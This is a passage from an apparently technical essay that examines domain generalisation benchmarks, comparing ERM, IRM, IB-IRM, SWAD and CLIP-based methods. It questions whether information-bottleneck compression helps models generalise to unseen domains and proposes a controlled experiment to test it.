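| test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 70.2% |

IRM beats ERM on average only when it is tuned with target labels, and only because of its results on the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, it averages 1.8 points less than ERM even with that tuning. The bottleneck methods have the same problem. IB-IRM succeeded on the coloured digits with noisy labels, but not when Ahuja and colleagues tuned it without target data.

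Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings. They also question the datasets, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons, and it isn't obvious why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify them.

Only the coloured digits have a shortcut that the dataset's designers deliberately built in and then weakened or reversed. In the other datasets, the pictures look different from one domain to the next, but they may not contain a shortcut like the grass. A method could therefore be very good at removing shortcuts and still gain little on those datasets.

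### Five datasets, with and without weight averaging

The nine original methods included no information bottleneck. Ahuja and colleagues later added their code for IB-ERM and IB-IRM to DomainBed, and Vuong and colleagues included IB-IRM in their 2025 comparison. They followed DomainBed's protocol but searched fewer settings, with a fixed learning rate and batch size and no dropout. Training ran for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 elsewhere. These are the accuracies (%) as printed:

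| Method | Average | DomainNet | Terra Incognita | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 66.5 | 85.5 | 73.5 |
| IRM | 61.6 | 33.9 | 47.6 | 64.3 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| IB-IRM | 62.6 | 35.1 | 43.4 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| DANN | 62.6 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 65.9 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| subspace alignment | 64.6 | 44.5 | 49.5 | 66.4 | 86.3 | 76.4 |
| SWAD | 66.9 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 88.1 | 79.1 |
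| SWAD + IRM | 65.4 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 70.4 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| SWAD + IB-IRM | 65.1 | 38.4 | 49.3 | 70.9 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| SWAD + DANN | 66.8 | 45.7 | 50.6 | 70.5 | 87.9 | 79.2 |
| SWAD + subspace alignment | 67.9 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 79.4 |

SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) trains a network with ERM and averages its weights over part of the training run, using the loss on validation images from the training domains to choose when averaging starts and stops. The result is a single network, so prediction takes no more compute than with ERM. The usual explanation for SWAD's performance is that the averaged weights lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that this also makes the network less sensitive to a change of domain. SWAD has no term for compression or invariance, yet its gain of 3.6 points over ERM is the largest of any single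 method in the table.

Subspace alignment is Vuong and colleagues' own method, which matches domains only among inputs that get the same predicted label probabilities. Inputs rarely get exactly the same probabilities, so the method learns 16 reference points, or prototypes, for each class and assigns each input to the nearest one. An adversary then learns to predict the domain from both the representation and the prototype, while the encoder learns to prevent this.

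A second loss pulls the representations towards the prototypes, of which there are 112 on PACS. If every representation landed exactly on a prototype, the encoder's output could carry at most 6.8 bits. The method that Vuong and colleagues offer as an alternative to compression may therefore compress quite a lot itself. The table has no row with this clustering loss alone.

### Checking the table

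ERM's printed VLCS score of 73.5 is almost certainly a misprint, and its printed average of 63.3 is right. The five printed scores average 62.5, but a VLCS score of 77.5 would bring the average to exactly 63.3, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 77.4 on VLCS.

The Office-Home score for IB-IRM is a bigger problem. It is 70.9 both with and without SWAD, whereas every other method gains between 3.5 and 6.1 points from SWAD on that dataset. Somebody may have copied the figure into the wrong row. The average can't confirm the score because it was calculated using 70.9, and Ahuja and colleagues report no Office-Home results to check it against. If IB-IRM had matched ERM on Office-Home, its average would be 61.7, about the same as IRM's.

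The doubtful score matters because IRM against IB-IRM is the only comparison in the table that adds a compression penalty to an otherwise similar method. IB-IRM leads by 1.0 point on average, but that lead comes entirely from the doubtful score. Across the other four datasets, IB-IRM is 0.4 points behind. With SWAD, it is 0.3 points behind across all five. So the table gives no good evidence that compression either helps or does much harm.

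Adding IB-IRM to SWAD lowers average accuracy from 66.9 to 65.1, but nearly all of the fall comes from DomainNet, where accuracy drops by 8.1 points. The average over the other four datasets changes by only 0.2. Adding IRM without the bottleneck already lowers DomainNet accuracy by 6.6 points, so the invariance penalty, rather than compression, is probably responsible for most of the drop. Perhaps the penalty slows learning, which would hurt most on a dataset with 345 classes and a limited number of training steps.

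Results on Terra Incognita show how misleading a small test can be. Ahuja and colleagues held out one camera location and found IB-IRM 4.3 points ahead of ERM, but Vuong and colleagues found it 2.7 points behind over all four locations.

### Large pretrained models

Both comparisons start from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet. Recent methods mostly start from CLIP or similar models, so it is unclear whether the methods have improved or only the models they start from. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) reran the tests on the five datasets with an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

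They also split the test pictures by how closely the pretrained model matched them to their correct labels before any fine-tuning. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the embedding of a picture and that of a text naming its label, such as "a photo of a dog". They called pictures above 0.21 well aligned and the rest poorly aligned. They dropped pictures below 0.15, because too many of those had the wrong label, and above 0.4, because those often had the label written in them.

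| Method | All pictures | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| trained on all domains, including the target | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the model worse than leaving it alone, by 6 points. CORAL stayed within a point of ERM, as it had in 2020. The methods that did well all try to keep what the model learned in pretraining. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and also uses the text encoder to regularise the outputs. MIRO keeps the mutual information between the new features and the pretrained ones high, which is close to the opposite of a bottleneck. (Teterwak and colleagues write that MIRO "minimizes"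 this information, but that would push the features away from the pretrained ones, and they list it among the methods that stay close to them.)

This is consistent with the argument for rich features, but it doesn't test compression because the comparison includes no bottleneck method. A bottleneck that removed only the useless parts of CLIP's representation might also do well.

With a model like this, "unseen" only means unseen during fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues found evidence that the pretraining data included pictures like those in the target domains, and they cite work by Mayilvahanan and others showing that such contamination substantially affects results. In Teterwak and colleagues' own test, however, having a similar picture in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly, while the alignment score predicted it much better. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for some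 poorly aligned pictures and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones.

They conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. I would put it less strongly, because poorly aligned pictures are also harder. The object is often small or surrounded by other things, and even the model trained on the target domains scores 15 points lower on them than on well-aligned ones. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because CLIPood trails that model by 6 points on well-aligned pictures and by 19 on poorly aligned ones.

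### What a higher score can come from

These accuracy tables include no estimates of I(X;Z) or I(Z;D), so they don't show which methods produced more minimal representations. A method's name is also a poor guide to how much information it discards. IB-IRM's practical penalty is the variance of the network's features (2,048 numbers per picture in the Terra Incognita test), and a network can lower it without losing any information by shrinking the features and enlarging the next layer's weights. Ahuja and colleagues also found the penalty much more effective on the second-to-last layer than on the final scores, where their theorems apply it.

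The ERM baseline already includes some compression. DomainBed trains every method on images with random crops, flips and colour changes, and converts a tenth of them to greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal", because it makes predictions less dependent on whatever the augmentation changes. If the colour changes already make ERM ignore a camera's tint, a bottleneck has less left to remove, and its small gain over ERM would understate the benefit of discarding the tint.

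A better experiment would vary compression and hold everything else fixed:

1. Use an encoder with added noise, so that I(X;Z) is finite, and train it with five compression weights, including zero. Do this with and without augmentation.
2. Add two marks to every picture, one made of random bits and one that reveals the domain. The experimenter then knows exactly how much of each there is to remove.
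3. Choose all other settings without target data, with the same number of trials for each compression weight.
4. Estimate I(X;Z|Y), and train probes for both marks on fresh pictures, giving the probes the label as well.
5. Compare accuracy in the hidden domain between models that are equally accurate on new pictures from the training domains. Otherwise a model that has simply learned too little would count as evidence against compression.

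If minimality improves generalisation, accuracy in the hidden domain should rise as the measured superfluous information falls, whether a penalty or augmentation removed it. If accuracy changes with the penalty weight but not with the measured information, the penalty is helping in some other way, such as by keeping the model's weights small. On PACS, with three repeats and one choice of the other settings, this test takes 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 120 training runs. Weight averaging needs no extra runs, because each run can supply both its final weights and an average of its weights over training.

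### Experiments that vary the bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues switched the compression and invariance penalties on and off separately in the linear unit tests with six environments. Compression helped most in the cow and camel problem, where the invariant features are fully informative. The invariance penalty alone helped most in a regression problem where the invariant features are partially informative, and both penalties helped in a classification problem of that kind. These results agree with their theory, but the problems are linear and artificial.

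Vuong and colleagues varied only the bottleneck's weight on PACS:

| Hidden domain | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| paintings | 89.8% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| cartoons | 82.4% | 82.2% | 75.9% |
| photographs | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| sketches | 82.6% | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| average of the four | 88.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |

More compression gave lower accuracy, and sketches account for more than three quarters of the total drop. When sketches are the held-out domain, the network trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons, where colour and texture can help identify the object. A compressed encoder may keep colour and texture but discard some of the information about shape, which is most of what a sketch contains. The results fit this explanation, which comes from Vuong and colleagues.

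But the table has no column for a weight of zero and doesn't report accuracy on the training domains. The average at a weight of 1 equals that of SWAD without a bottleneck, so mild compression seems to have made no difference. At a weight of 100, the network tested on sketches may have done badly on its training domains too. The results are good evidence against strong compression with this penalty, but they don't show whether the cause was a lost invariant feature or failed training.

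Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, varied the width of a network's bottleneck. Their data came from six dynamical systems, such as the Lorenz attractor, each with three quantities that change over time. A random projection turned these quantities into ten noisy numbers at each time step, and the network had to predict the next step. They trained it on some of the systems under many projections, then tested it on new projections of those systems and on the systems left out of training.

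The model combines a recurrent network with fixed weights, a narrow layer trained by gradient descent, and a linear readout. Without the narrow layer, it fitted the training data but failed on both new projections and new systems. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that this bottleneck is necessary for generalisation. However, the narrow layer is also the only part that learns a representation, so removing it removes that learning as well as the compression. A trained layer as wide as the recurrent network would have been a fairer control.

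The loss on new systems fell as the layer widened from very narrow to ten units, the size of the input, and rose slightly beyond that. Three units were too few, although only three quantities actually changed.

Linear algebra probably explains most of this. A fixed linear readout from k units can only produce outputs in a k-dimensional space, while the random projections point in all ten directions. With three units, the readout can reproduce at most about 30% of the variance across projections, however good the representation is. Ten units may therefore be the smallest width that is sufficient for this readout. If so, the experiment only weakly supports discarding what the task doesn't need, since extra width did little harm. It supports keeping what the task does need much more strongly, because going below the sufficient width hurt performance substantially.

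A layer's width also doesn't determine how much information it holds. A single unit with unlimited precision can in principle store any amount, and Rajpal and Goodman found that even the wider layers mainly used about three dimensions.

Their results also bear on how to choose settings. Across the trained models, the loss on new projections of familiar systems correlated at 0.34 with the loss on new systems. When they held task difficulty fixed, the correlation fell to 0.03. Picking the model with the lowest validation loss would have been hardly better than picking one at random, although the two losses were usually of similar size, so a bad pick would not have done much harm.
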